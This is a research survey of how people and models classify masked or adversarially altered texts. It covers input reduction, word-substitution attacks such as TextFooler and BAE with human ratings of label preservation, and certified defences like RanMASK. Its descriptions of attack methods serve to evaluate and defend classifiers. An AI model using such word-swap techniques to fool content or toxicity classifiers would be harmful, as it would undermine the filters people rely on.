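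Yan and colleagues asked three evaluators to predict the labels of 100 texts from the output of three methods, and to rate from 1 to 5 how well each output let them do so. HINT, which Yan and colleagues developed, scored 4.37, VMASK scored 4.13, and HAN, which also shows how important each sentence is, scored 3.89.

HINT also displayed the text's topics and the sentiment of each sentence, so its higher score doesn't prove that it chose better words. The scores are ratings, so they don't measure how many labels people got right. The evaluators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.37, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

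*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) measured people's accuracy and varied whether the visible words were next to each other. Three annotators classified each of 100 film reviews from about 30% of its text. The reviews averaged 728 words, so annotators typically saw a little over 200 words. The paper also introduces FRESH, a method for selecting text.

| Visible part of the review | People's accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 4) |
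|---|---|---|
| Passages that people had marked as evidence | 99% | 3.44 |
| Passage selected by FRESH | 92% | 3.31 |
| Separate words selected by FRESH | 87% | 3.23 |
| Random passage | 84% | 3.18 |
| Random separate words | 65% | 2.09 |

People classified reviews correctly 84% of the time with 70% of the text hidden, as long as the rest was one unbroken passage. Their accuracy fell to 65% when the same amount of text was shown as scattered words, probably because they could no longer see what each word referred to or whether "not" came before it. Models trained on FRESH's selections scored about 94% whether the words were scattered or together. The masking rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a text is for people to classify.

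The study also asked people to read part of a text and judge whether an answer to a question about it was true. They were right 87% of the time when shown the evidence that other people had marked, and 65% when shown a random passage. A random passage may miss the fact that settles the question, since that fact may appear only once, whereas a film reviewer usually repeats the verdict.

*The Explanation Game* gives the same extracted words to people and to a simple trained model. Two annotators saw the words as a shuffled cloud for 200 IMDB reviews and 200 SNLI pairs. For SNLI, they also saw the whole hypothesis, so the extracted words came only from the premise. In half of the tests below, an attention method selected the words. In the other half, the word selector was trained together with the model that received its words.

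| Task | Who chose the words | Visible words | People | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Attention | 5 | 88% | 88% |
| IMDB | Selector trained with the model | about 3 | 89% | 92% |
| SNLI | Attention | 4, from the premise | 83% | 72% |
| SNLI | Selector trained with the model | about 3, from the premise | 70% | 79% |

On IMDB, people and the model did about equally well. On SNLI, people did better than the model when attention chose the words, probably because they could work out how the words fitted together, but the model did better when it was trained jointly with the selector. A selector and a model that train together can learn to use a word as a signal for a label even when the word isn't a reason for that label. The researchers banned stop words from the selection to make this harder, but the SNLI results suggest that the selected words still helped the model more than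 they helped people.

### Input reduction

A model can also stay confident about fragments that mean very little to people. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with a procedure called input reduction. A program repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest importance score and recalculates the scores, as long as the model's answer stays the same. It tries several orders of deletion to find the shortest possible fragment.

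One SNLI premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The hypothesis, "Two man is dancing on the street", contradicts it. Input reduction shortened the hypothesis to "dancing", and the model still predicted "contradiction", though its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.71. A person who saw only "dancing" would more likely say it follows from the premise.

Feng and colleagues ran the procedure on SNLI, questions about a passage and questions about a picture. They left the premise, passage or picture intact and shortened the hypotheses to 1.5 words on average and the questions to 2.3. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model had got right and gave the original and shortened versions to separate groups of crowd workers.

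| Task | People's score on originals | People's score on shortened versions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for questions about a passage, where they measure how much a person's answer overlaps with the right one. The workers also preferred a fragment with randomly chosen words about as often as the one from input reduction.

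On SNLI, people's accuracy averaged over the three labels fell from 69% to 47% with the shortened versions, but guessing would give 33%. Some of the shortened versions evidently still helped, so Feng and colleagues' conclusion that they "lack information to support the prediction of any label" is too strong for SNLI. The human tests covered only tasks with two inputs. Feng and colleagues report similar model behaviour on film reviews, but they didn't test people on them.

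The model was right about every shortened example because the comparison only included examples it had already got right, and the program only made deletions that left its answer unchanged. Its perfect score therefore can't be compared directly with people's scores, and doesn't show that it broke the limit on what anyone can infer from the remaining words. The model's confidence is a better sign of a problem. One question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gave practice grounds for two teams. The program deleted "Broncos" first, so nobody could tell which team the question meant, yet the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9.

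Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to assign low confidence to fragments. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction*, found that overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. They used RoBERTa to check claims against written evidence, and input reduction produced very short claims even when the model's confidence matched its accuracy or fell below it.

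Kruengkrai and Yamagishi also trained new models on the shortened claims. These models reached 81%, 94% and 91% accuracy on three datasets, within four percentage points of models trained on the full claims. When each claim was instead reduced to the same number of randomly chosen words, accuracy was 75%, 79% and 72%. They conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns that people don't recognise.

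However, the fragments may also leak the label, because the program kept whichever words preserved the first model's answer, and that answer was usually right. Even length can be a clue. In one dataset, the fragments averaged 11.9 words or word pieces for supported claims and 3.1 for refuted claims. The random versions had the same lengths, so length could have raised their accuracy too.

Giving the fragments to other models provides better evidence for shared patterns. Feng and colleagues fed 150 shortened SNLI hypotheses to a model with a different design, and it gave the same answer as the first model 81.3% of the time. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, also found that fragments carried over between models and between types of text. Models that learn the same spurious keywords, such as "nobody" in SNLI,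 would produce these results.

Feng and colleagues then retrained their models to be less confident about the fragments, much as MASKER later did for texts with most of their words masked. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the program could no longer shorten texts as far. People's score on the shortened questions about passages rose from 31.7 to 51.6, though their accuracy on neutral SNLI pairs fell slightly. Longpre and colleagues found that the same kind of penalty didn't help question-answering models handle new kinds of text or attacks, which suggests that making the fragments more meaningful to people doesn't necessarily make a model more robust.

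### Comparing people with large language models

Recent studies have hidden words from LLMs too. *LEX-EC* (2026) masked the words that serve as evidence of a writer's personality. In posts where students introduced themselves, the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's answers and the extraversion labels fell from 0.23 to 0.06. This large relative drop is hard to interpret without people's answers to the same masked posts. If people did equally badly, the masks had probably removed most of the evidence, but if they did much better, the LLM had relied too heavily on the masked words.

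Studies that hide the same words from people and an LLM on several tasks are hard to find, so the existing human results can't settle whether LLMs depend on keywords more than people do. If LLM scores differed from the human results on beer reviews or SNLI, the cause could be differences in the texts, the hidden words or the instructions. A fair test would give people and the LLM the same masked and unmasked texts, and allow "can't tell" as an answer. It would also need both short and long reviews, because masking does much less harm when a text repeats its evidence.

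*Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) masks only words that name the writer's own emotion, such as "angry" in "I have felt extremely angry". It leaves "sad" visible in "I feel he was sad", because that word describes someone else. Masking both kinds of word would make it harder to tell whether a model had lost evidence about the writer or only about another person.

LLMs may have seen the original text in training. A model that remembers a published review can fill in the hidden word and classify the review more accurately than the visible words alone would allow. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests for such memory by hiding a long word in each exam question and asking six models to supply it. It estimates that a random guess would be correct about 0.002% of the time. But a correct answer doesn't prove that a model remembers the question, because some words are easy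 to predict from their neighbours, as "stepping" is before "stone". Testing models on texts written after their training would avoid this problem.

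## How people read texts that an attack has altered

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) argue in *Elephant in the Room* that only people can judge whether an altered text has kept its label. They point out that if attacks did not have to preserve the label, a program could fool a sentiment classifier simply by replacing "amazing" with "awful".

Several teams have asked people that question, and their results for the same attack range from 41% to 93%. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers asked and how they counted the answers.

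### TextFooler's own judges

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler's output on people in the paper that introduced the attack. They took 100 MR sentences altered to fool an LSTM and 100 SNLI pairs altered to fool BERT, and shuffled them with the originals. Two native English speakers with a university-level education labelled each text. The labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of the MR cases and 85% of the SNLI cases.

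In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a child with wet hair holding a beach ball. The hypothesis "The child is at the beach" is neutral, since people also use beach balls in gardens. TextFooler changed the hypothesis to "The youngster is at the shore", and BERT's prediction switched to entailment. The new wording gives a reader no more reason to think the child is at the beach.

The attack had succeeded on about 96% of the texts that each model originally classified correctly, so most of its successes were real mistakes by the models. With 100 texts per task, chance alone could move the agreement rates by five to seven points either way. People also don't always give a borderline sentence the same label when they see it twice, so agreement would probably fall short of 100% even if the attack changed nothing. Jin and colleagues don't report how often that happened, so it's hard to say how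 much of the 8% and 15% disagreement TextFooler caused.

### People and programs attack the same reviews

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* compares TextFooler with human attackers. The researchers asked 43 crowd workers to fool a RoBERTa classifier that labelled 93.8% of IMDB reviews correctly. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. The screen showed the classifier's new confidence after each change and used colours to mark the words that most influenced its prediction.

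This produced 170 altered reviews. The researchers then ran four automatic attacks on the same originals: TextFooler, BAE, Genetic, and SememePSO. Genetic combines and mutates sets of replacements over several rounds, and SememePSO looks for replacements that share the original word's basic units of meaning.

People who had not taken part in the attacks rated the sentiment of each version from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Each text had between three and four raters on average. A mean rating below 3 counted as negative and one above 3 as positive. The mean ratings for the unaltered reviews correlated with the original labels at 0.89, so the raters were generally reliable.

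Among the altered reviews that fooled the classifier, 93% of TextFooler's kept their original sentiment, compared with 82% to 86% for the other three programs and 58% for the human attackers.

One reviewer recommended a film to anyone who had trouble sleeping and called it one of the "dullest" they had ever seen. TextFooler changed only "dullest" to "neatest", so people reading the whole review could still see the advice to put the film on for an afternoon nap. RoBERTa now classified the review as positive, but the raters gave it an average of 1.0, the lowest possible score. The original had scored 1.9, though with so few raters the difference may be chance.

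BAE changed the same word, "dullest", to "liest", which isn't a word, and this also turned the classifier's answer positive. "Liest" isn't praise, so the classifier had probably depended on "dullest", and the rest of the review probably provided too little other evidence for a negative answer.

The human attackers' low score has a different cause. They evidently often changed the classifier's answer by changing what the review said, in which case the new answer was right. When their changes altered the classifier's answer, 58% of the reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 90% when the changes failed. Their successful changes moved the average rating by 1.15 points, compared with 0.28 for TextFooler. In a practice round without the rule about meaning, they succeeded 86% of the time, and the rule cut this to 49%.

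TextFooler also had many more chances to find a word that the classifier misjudges. Its successful, sentiment-preserving attacks took 515 queries on average, while people's took 11. People choose words by their meaning, so their successful changes are more likely to alter the text's meaning.

### Altered texts that deserve a new label

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an attack changes "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The classifier's answer changes from negative to positive, which counts as a successful attack even though the new answer is correct. In another example, a film "never manages" to bring its characters and ideas together, and the BAE attack changes this to "still manages".

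TCAB is a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks. Asthana and colleagues ran twelve attack methods against BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another network of the same general kind, on three sentiment datasets and three toxicity datasets. Some of the methods replace words and others only change letters. Five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median, or middle, rating. A text kept its label if the median was on the correct side of 3. (For tweets with a neutral label, it had to be exactly 3.)

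| Dataset | Label preservation, all attacks | Label preservation, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 52% | 41% |
| SST-2 | 51% | 43% |
| Tweets about climate change | 48% | 54% |
| Wikipedia comments | 81% | 74% |
| Hatebase (tweets) | 81% | 82% |
| Civil Comments (news sites) | 81% | 80% |

TextFooler's 41% on IMDB is far from the 93% in the comparison with human attackers, although both studies used reviews from the same dataset. The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap. Part of it may arise because TCAB counts a positive or negative text with a median of 3, the middle of the scale, as having lost its label, while the other study left out texts with a mean of exactly 3.

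Results for the attacks that only change letters suggest that the rating procedure also explains some of the label changes. DeepWordBug turned "amateurish" into "aateurish", which most readers can still decipher. Yet according to the raters, only 58% of its SST-2 texts and 48% of its climate tweets kept their labels. Such misspellings are unlikely to have reversed the sentiment of so many texts. The raters might have given some texts a different label even without the attack, but Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of unaltered texts for comparison. TCAB's sentiment figures therefore probably overstate how often replacing words changes the label.

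### What stricter filters do to the success rate

The wording of the question also affects the result. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" if the texts share most of their words, even when the meaning differs. Jin and colleagues had asked about similarity and reported an average rating of 0.91 for MR on a scale from 0 to 1.

Morris and colleagues showed people the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Ten people judged each of 100 texts for each attack and dataset. On a scale from 1 to 5, TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the Genetic attack averaged 2.70. On MR, TextFooler scored 3.37, or 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies attacked different classifiers, but the wording of the question probably accounts for much of the gap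 between 0.59 and 0.91.

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler. It requires a similarity of at least 0.9 between the vectors of the old and new words, where TextFooler's code accepts 0.5, and at least 0.98 between the vectors of the original and altered texts. It also rejects any change that a grammar checker flags. They chose these thresholds so that people would agree, on average, that the meaning was intact. Average ratings rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell sharply.

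| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop came from requiring the two words to be close in meaning. When Morris and colleagues removed this requirement and kept the other two, the success rate rose to 53% on MR and 87% on IMDB. Removing only the grammar check raised the rate by less than two points on every dataset.

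TextFooler's sentence filter compares each new version of a text with the previous one. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, measured how much this helps the attack by making the filter compare every version with the original instead, using the same thresholds. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

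BERT may be wrong about more attacked texts than the 5% to 15% in these results, because a strict filter also rejects replacements that leave the correct label unchanged. One reviewer told readers who disliked religious films to avoid a film, but otherwise called it "a passable date film". TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable", and BERT's answer switched from negative to positive. TFAdjusted found no change to this review that both passed its filters and fooled BERT, so the review counts as a success for BERT, even though few readers would take "presentable" as much higher praise.

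The few attacks that pass the filters can expose clear mistakes. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", TFAdjusted changed only "film" to "films", and BERT then classified the sentence as positive.

Strict filters also let some bad changes through. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took grammatical news items and put wrong endings on an average of 4.37 verbs in each. LanguageTool, the grammar checker in TFAdjusted, reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item. Wrong verb forms also pass the word filter easily, because different forms of the same word have very similar vectors.

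TextFooler's sentence filter has a related weakness, because it mostly measures how many words the original and altered texts share. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with their opposites, the vectors of the two texts stayed about as similar as when they used synonyms.

### Judging one replacement at a time

Hauser and colleagues asked people about individual replacements instead of whole texts. They collected 100 replacements from each of four attacks on AG News and Yelp and showed each one in an extract of about 11 words. Five people rated how far they agreed that the change preserved the extract's meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

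| Attack | Average rating | Share rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE scored worst even though it has the strictest sentence filter of the four. This is probably because BERT generates BAE's replacements without the original word as input.

From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimated how many successful attacks are valid, which they define as containing only acceptable replacements. If v is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words, then

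share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) · vⁱ

For TextFooler, v is about 0.24, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. Averaged over all attacks, about 4% of TextFooler's successes and 1% of BAE's are valid by this standard. These averages are the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

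The formula assumes that whether one replacement is acceptable doesn't depend on the others in the same text. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, because readers probably become stricter when a sentence contains several odd words. But good replacements may also cluster in certain texts, which would make the estimate too low. In the extreme case, all the acceptable replacements would fall in the same quarter of the texts, and 24% of the attacks would be valid however many words each one changed.

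Chiang and Lee checked replacements against a dictionary. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which lists them separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS ignores which sense the text uses. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a synonym in that sense. "Urge" is a synonym only in another sense, as when a travel agent recommends that people stay at home.

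Chiang and Lee examined about 26,600 replacements in news items that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. Only 20% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% were synonyms in another sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a verb in a different tense. TextFooler's table of vectors was no better, since among the 30 words closest to the original, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in the wrong one.

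These figures depend on a program that guessed the sense of each word, and on WordNet's lists, which don't include every reasonable replacement. No human raters took part. The results explain why people reject so many replacements, but they don't show how many of the altered texts readers would label differently. For example, "I highly urge it" is strange English, but a reader would still take it as praise.

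### Why readers reject a replacement but keep the label

A film review can have many meanings but only two possible labels, so most changes of meaning don't change the label. One reviewer in TCAB compares watching a film to biting into a plum and finding a mouthful of "rotten pulp and living worms". When BAE changed "rotten" to "fresh", RoBERTa's prediction switched to positive. Any rater would say that "fresh" doesn't preserve the meaning of "rotten", but would still conclude from the mention of worms that the reviewer didn't like the film.

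If a review contains five complaints and an attack turns one of them into a compliment, readers can see that the meaning has changed, but the other four complaints still make the review negative. The raters who judged single replacements saw only about 11 words, so they would often have missed the other four. "The acting is amateurish" contains only one complaint, so a bad replacement changes the label as well as the meaning. Long reviews should therefore keep their labels more often than short extracts. TCAB offers little support for this, since the rates for IMDB and SST-2 are nearly equal, but its ratings may be too noisy to show the difference.

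Readers also know many words that the classifier has hardly seen. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the AG News training data, while the replacements occurred a median of 18 times. This supports the earlier explanation that rare replacements mislead the classifier.

Hauser and colleagues made BERT less vulnerable to attack by retraining it on unfamiliar words. They added copies of the training texts in which a program had randomly replaced up to 40% of the words, selecting which to replace from those that mattered most to the classifier. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on AG News and from 90% to 30% on Yelp, and accuracy on unaltered texts barely changed.

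The title's claim that BERT is robust is stronger than this evidence supports. Most of the altered texts are poor paraphrases, so they can't show that BERT fails on texts with the same meaning. But a sentiment classifier still makes a mistake when it gives a positive label to a review that describes a mouthful of living worms, whether or not "fresh" was a fair substitute for "rotten".

### A corrected success rate

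To count only the model's mistakes, one can multiply the attack success rate by label preservation. Let S be the event that an attack changes a correct answer, and L the event that readers still give the altered text its original label. The share of texts on which the model makes a demonstrable mistake is

P(S and L) = P(S) · P(L given S)

The second factor, the share of reviews that kept their sentiment, should be calculated from successful attacks only. The human attackers kept the sentiment in 58% of the reviews that fooled the classifier and 90% of those that didn't, or about 74% overall. Using the overall figure would wrongly give a corrected rate of 36% instead of 28%.

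The table applies the formula to the results in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Label preservation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |

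People did better than BAE and the Genetic attack on the uncorrected success rate but came last after the correction. TextFooler and SememePSO were nearly tied before the correction, but TextFooler was ten points ahead after it.

The same calculation gives 88% for the LSTM on MR and 81% for BERT on SNLI in Jin and colleagues' results. TCAB's figures for TextFooler give much lower rates, 40% on SST-2 and 21% on IMDB. The 21% is hard to reconcile with the 92% in the table, because both are for the same attack on the same kind of review. Lower label preservation explains only part of the difference. TextFooler's success rate on IMDB was also just 51% in TCAB, probably in part because Asthana and colleagues stopped each attack after 500 queries, fewer than TextFooler needed on average in the study with human attackers. A corrected rate therefore depends on the classifier, the search limit and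 the raters as well as the attack.

The corrected rate is also a minimum. TextFooler stops at the first change that fools the classifier, and people check the label only afterwards. If that change reversed the sentiment, the text is not counted in the corrected rate, even though a different replacement might have fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment. The 72% of reviews on which the human attackers produced no demonstrable mistake include many that TextFooler altered successfully.

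### Undecided readers, baseline errors and voting

The formula treats every altered text as having either kept or lost its label, so it has no category for texts that readers can't decide on. Of the about 1,190 texts that people rated, the study with human attackers excluded 80 with a mean rating of exactly 3.0, and it doesn't report which attacks they came from. If they were spread evenly across the attacks, counting them as not preserved would lower TextFooler's label preservation from 93% to 87% and its corrected rate from 92% to 86%. The human attackers' scores could drop more, because their changes moved the ratings furthest and may have left more reviews at 3.0.

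A mean of 3.0 can also come from different reactions. Three raters may all answer 3 because they find the review balanced or unclear, or they may answer 1, 3 and 5 because they read it in opposite ways. The beer-review study, which made evaluators guess and then say whether the guess was random, distinguished these cases better than any of the substitution studies.

Readers also make mistakes on texts that nobody has altered. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, measured these mistakes by having five crowd workers label each of 100 altered texts per dataset, as well as the originals. Their attack replaces words with the WordNet synonyms that move the classifier's internal representation of the text furthest towards another label. In one news item, the attack changed "Osaka school killer" to "Osaka school slayer",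 and the classifier changed its label for the item, a report of an execution, from World to Sports.

| Dataset | Readers' accuracy on originals | Readers' accuracy on altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92% | 90% |
| AG News | 90% | 81% |

On IMDB, readers mislabelled 10% of the altered reviews, but they also mislabelled 8% of the originals. Attributing all 10 points to the attack would overstate its effect on readers fivefold. On AG News, the attack succeeded about 87% of the time, and readers labelled 81% of the altered texts correctly. Multiplying these figures gives a corrected success rate of 70%. However, readers labelled only 90% of the originals correctly. Dividing 81% by 90% raises the estimate of label preservation to 90% and the corrected success rate to 78%. This adjustment is rough, because the attack may have affected difficult texts more than easy ones. A more exact method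 would keep only the texts whose originals readers labelled correctly and count how many they still label correctly after the attack.

Similarity ratings need a baseline too. When Meng and Wattenhofer asked people to compare some IMDB reviews with exact copies, the average rating was 4.13 out of 5, although every answer should have been 5. The altered reviews scored 3.40, which is 1.60 below a perfect score but only 0.73 below the average for exact copies.

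The way a study combines its raters' answers can determine a text's label. If five people rate a review 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5, the median is 2 and the majority is negative, but the mean is 3.2, which counts as positive. Meng and Wattenhofer used the majority, TCAB used the median, and the study with human attackers used the mean.

Majority voting also hides moderate drops in individual readers' accuracy. Suppose each reader independently gives the correct sentiment 95% of the time for original reviews and 85% of the time for altered ones. A majority of five would then be correct 99.9% of the time for the originals and 97% for the altered reviews, so label preservation by majority vote would still look almost perfect even though the individual error rate had tripled.

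## Why the same attack gives different results on different tasks

A majority vote can also make a classifier harder to attack. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, proposed RanMASK, a defence that takes a vote among the classifier's predictions on many randomly masked copies of a text. The results below come from the longer journal version by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023). RanMASK works much better on news topics than on film reviews, for reasons that also help explain why attacks affect some tasks more than others.

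### Voting on masked copies

RanMASK makes 1,000 copies of a text and masks the same share of words in each, chosen at random for each copy. It runs a classifier on every copy and returns the most common label. The classifier is a RoBERTa model that Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned on texts masked at the same rate, so that it could classify text with missing words.

In one example, BERT classifies "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" as positive, but changes its answer when "expend" replaces "spend". If RanMASK hides four of the seven words in each copy of the review, the replaced word is visible in only 43% of the copies. In the other 57%, the altered review is identical to the original, so the attack can't affect the votes on those copies.

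The table shows RanMASK's accuracy on 1,000 ordinary test texts from each dataset, with no attack.

| Masking rate | AG News (topic) | SST-2 (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| 60% | 95.7% | 84.3% |
| 80% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 49.6% |

With 90% of the words hidden, RanMASK still finds the right topic for most news items, but it does no better than guessing on film reviews. Zeng and colleagues explain that sentiment largely depends on a few specific words, which a high masking rate is likely to hide. They imagine a text with one positive word, "love", among neutral words. At masking rates below 50%, "love" is visible in most of the masked copies, so the vote is correct. At higher rates, most copies contain only neutral words.

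This example assumes that the classifier gives the wrong label when only neutral words are visible. If it guessed at random, about 55% of the copies would vote "positive" even at a masking rate of 90%, and the review would still get the right label. A classifier that always chooses "negative" when there is no evidence would label the negative reviews correctly and the positive ones incorrectly, so its accuracy would be about 50%, as it was on SST-2.

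A topic can survive the same treatment because a news item usually has several words that suggest it. Suppose that 8 of the 40 words in an item do so, and that each copy shows 4 words. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k words out of n, the chance that a copy shows at least one topic word is

1 − C(32, 4) / C(40, 4) = 1 − 35,960 / 91,390 = 0.61

The right topic would win by 61% to 39% even if all the other copies voted for the same wrong topic. By contrast, if a 20-word review has only one sentiment word and each copy shows two words, that word is visible in only 10% of the copies.

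However, most SST-2 sentences must contain more than one useful word. If a sentence had only one, that word would be visible in only 20% of the copies at a masking rate of 80%, yet RanMASK's accuracy at that rate was still 81.4%. If a 20-word sentence had three sentiment words, at least one would be visible in 51% of the copies at 80% masking and in 28% at 90%. The sudden drop in accuracy between those two rates would therefore fit a typical sentence having about three sentiment words.

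Negation may add to the problem. At a masking rate of 80%, a copy of a 20-word review shows both "not" and "good" only 3% of the time, but "good" without "not" 17% of the time. The vote would then tend to count "not good" as praise. The topic of a news article seldom depends on such a combination.

The result of 49.6% may also reflect a failure in training. Zeng and colleagues report that they couldn't train a usable classifier on SST-2 at masking rates of 90% or more. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar collapse on IMDB, where RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50.0% at a masking rate of 95%. The method introduced in that paper, which deletes words instead of masking them, still reached 85.6% with 95% of the words deleted. The remaining words must have contained enough evidence for a vote to work, so the masks probably prevented the network from learning to use it.

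These accuracies also can't be compared directly with those of people who read a single masked text. Masking limits what anyone can infer from each copy, but RanMASK combines 1,000 copies with different words masked, so nearly every word of the original is visible in at least one of them. Its 91.1% accuracy on AG News doesn't mean that a person or a model could usually identify a topic from four random words.

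### What the certificate guarantees

RanMASK also provides a robustness certificate. If an attack changes d words, some copies will hide all of them. Those copies are identical to copies of the original text, so the classifier gives the same answers. Only a copy that shows at least one changed word can change its vote. For a text with h words, of which k are visible in each copy, the share of such copies is

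Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

Let p be the share of copies of the original text that vote for the right label. Let β be the same share among only those copies that show at least one of the positions the attack changes. In the worst case, the attack turns all the correct votes in this group into wrong ones. The right label is still certain to win if

p − βΔ > 0.5

Suppose an attack changes 5 words in a 40-word news item and each copy shows 4 words. Then Δ is 1 − 52,360/91,390, or 0.427. Zeng and colleagues treat β as equal to p, so the condition becomes 0.573p > 0.5, and the right label needs more than 87% of the original votes. For 95% confidence, the program uses a cautious estimate of p from 5,000 masked copies.

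Treating β as equal to p is risky. Zeng and colleagues checked the approximation by averaging over randomly chosen positions, but an attacker would choose to change the keywords, and copies that show a keyword are probably classified correctly more often than other copies. In the "love" example, every copy that shows "love" is classified correctly, so β is 1. Setting β to 1 is always safe, but the news item would then need about 93% of the votes instead of 87%.

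In the reported test, RanMASK's answer was guaranteed to stay the same for more than half of the AG News items when any five or fewer words were changed. For SST-2, the guarantee covered changes of up to two words, at masking rates that lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points.

Both of these sizes appear to be one word too high, so the corrected sizes would be four words for AG News and one for SST-2. The published procedure increases d until the condition fails, then returns the value at which it failed. This gives impossible results, such as a one-word certificate on AG News at a masking rate of 40%. At that rate, a changed word is visible in 60% of the copies, so an attack could leave fewer than half of the votes intact. When Huang and colleagues ran RanMASK on AG News, their median certified size was one word lower than the published one at all three masking rates that both teams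 tried.

The gap between the tasks remains, largely because they tolerate different masking rates. A changed word is visible in 10% of the copies when 90% of the words are masked, but in 70% of them when 30% are masked. Topic classification still works at the 90% rate, so each changed word affects few votes. For SST-2, Zeng and colleagues chose a 30% rate for their tests against attacks, to keep accuracy high. At that rate, the condition can't certify a prediction against even one changed word.

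### Guarantees that cover too much

A certificate also covers changes that reverse the correct label, such as the earlier swap of "dreadful" for "awesome". Zeng and colleagues exclude such changes from their definition of adversarial examples, but their proof does not use this restriction.

Let m be the smallest number of word changes needed to change a text's correct label. A certificate covering m or more word changes guarantees that the classifier mislabels at least one altered version of the text. In a short film review, m is often 1. Turning a 40-word football report into a business story usually takes many more changes. A small certified size on SST-2 can therefore be a sign that the classifier responds to changes that should alter its label, and a larger size would sometimes be worse. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that sentiment may rest on a single adjective,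 while fake-news detection typically uses features spread across the text.

The argument for such broad guarantees is that defenders don't know which replacements an attacker will use, and a guarantee for a fixed list of synonyms doesn't cover replacements outside that list.

Other researchers accept that limitation and certify only synonym swaps. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, allow each word's nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors as replacements. They then calculate how far any combination of these replacements could move the classifier's output. Their bound uses the largest possible slope of the output, M, and its largest possible curvature, T. If a replacement changes a single input number by δ, the output changes by at most

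M|δ| + ½T|δ|²

With M = 0.5, T = 2 and δ = 0.2, the limit is 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. In the worst case, the score for the right label falls by 0.14 and the score for another label rises by the same amount, so the classifier's answer is safe if the right label leads by more than 0.28. Training penalizes M and T so that the network learns to respond more smoothly.

Bouri and colleagues certified 90.7% of texts in a Yahoo dataset in this way. They derived the bounds for LSTMs and convolutional networks, not for BERT or LLMs. The guarantee also depends on the neighbours being real synonyms, which may be a bigger problem for some tasks than others. A close neighbour of "midfielder" is likely to be another football word, which leaves the topic unchanged. A close neighbour of a sentiment word may express a different opinion, as the swap of "riveting" for "baffling" showed.

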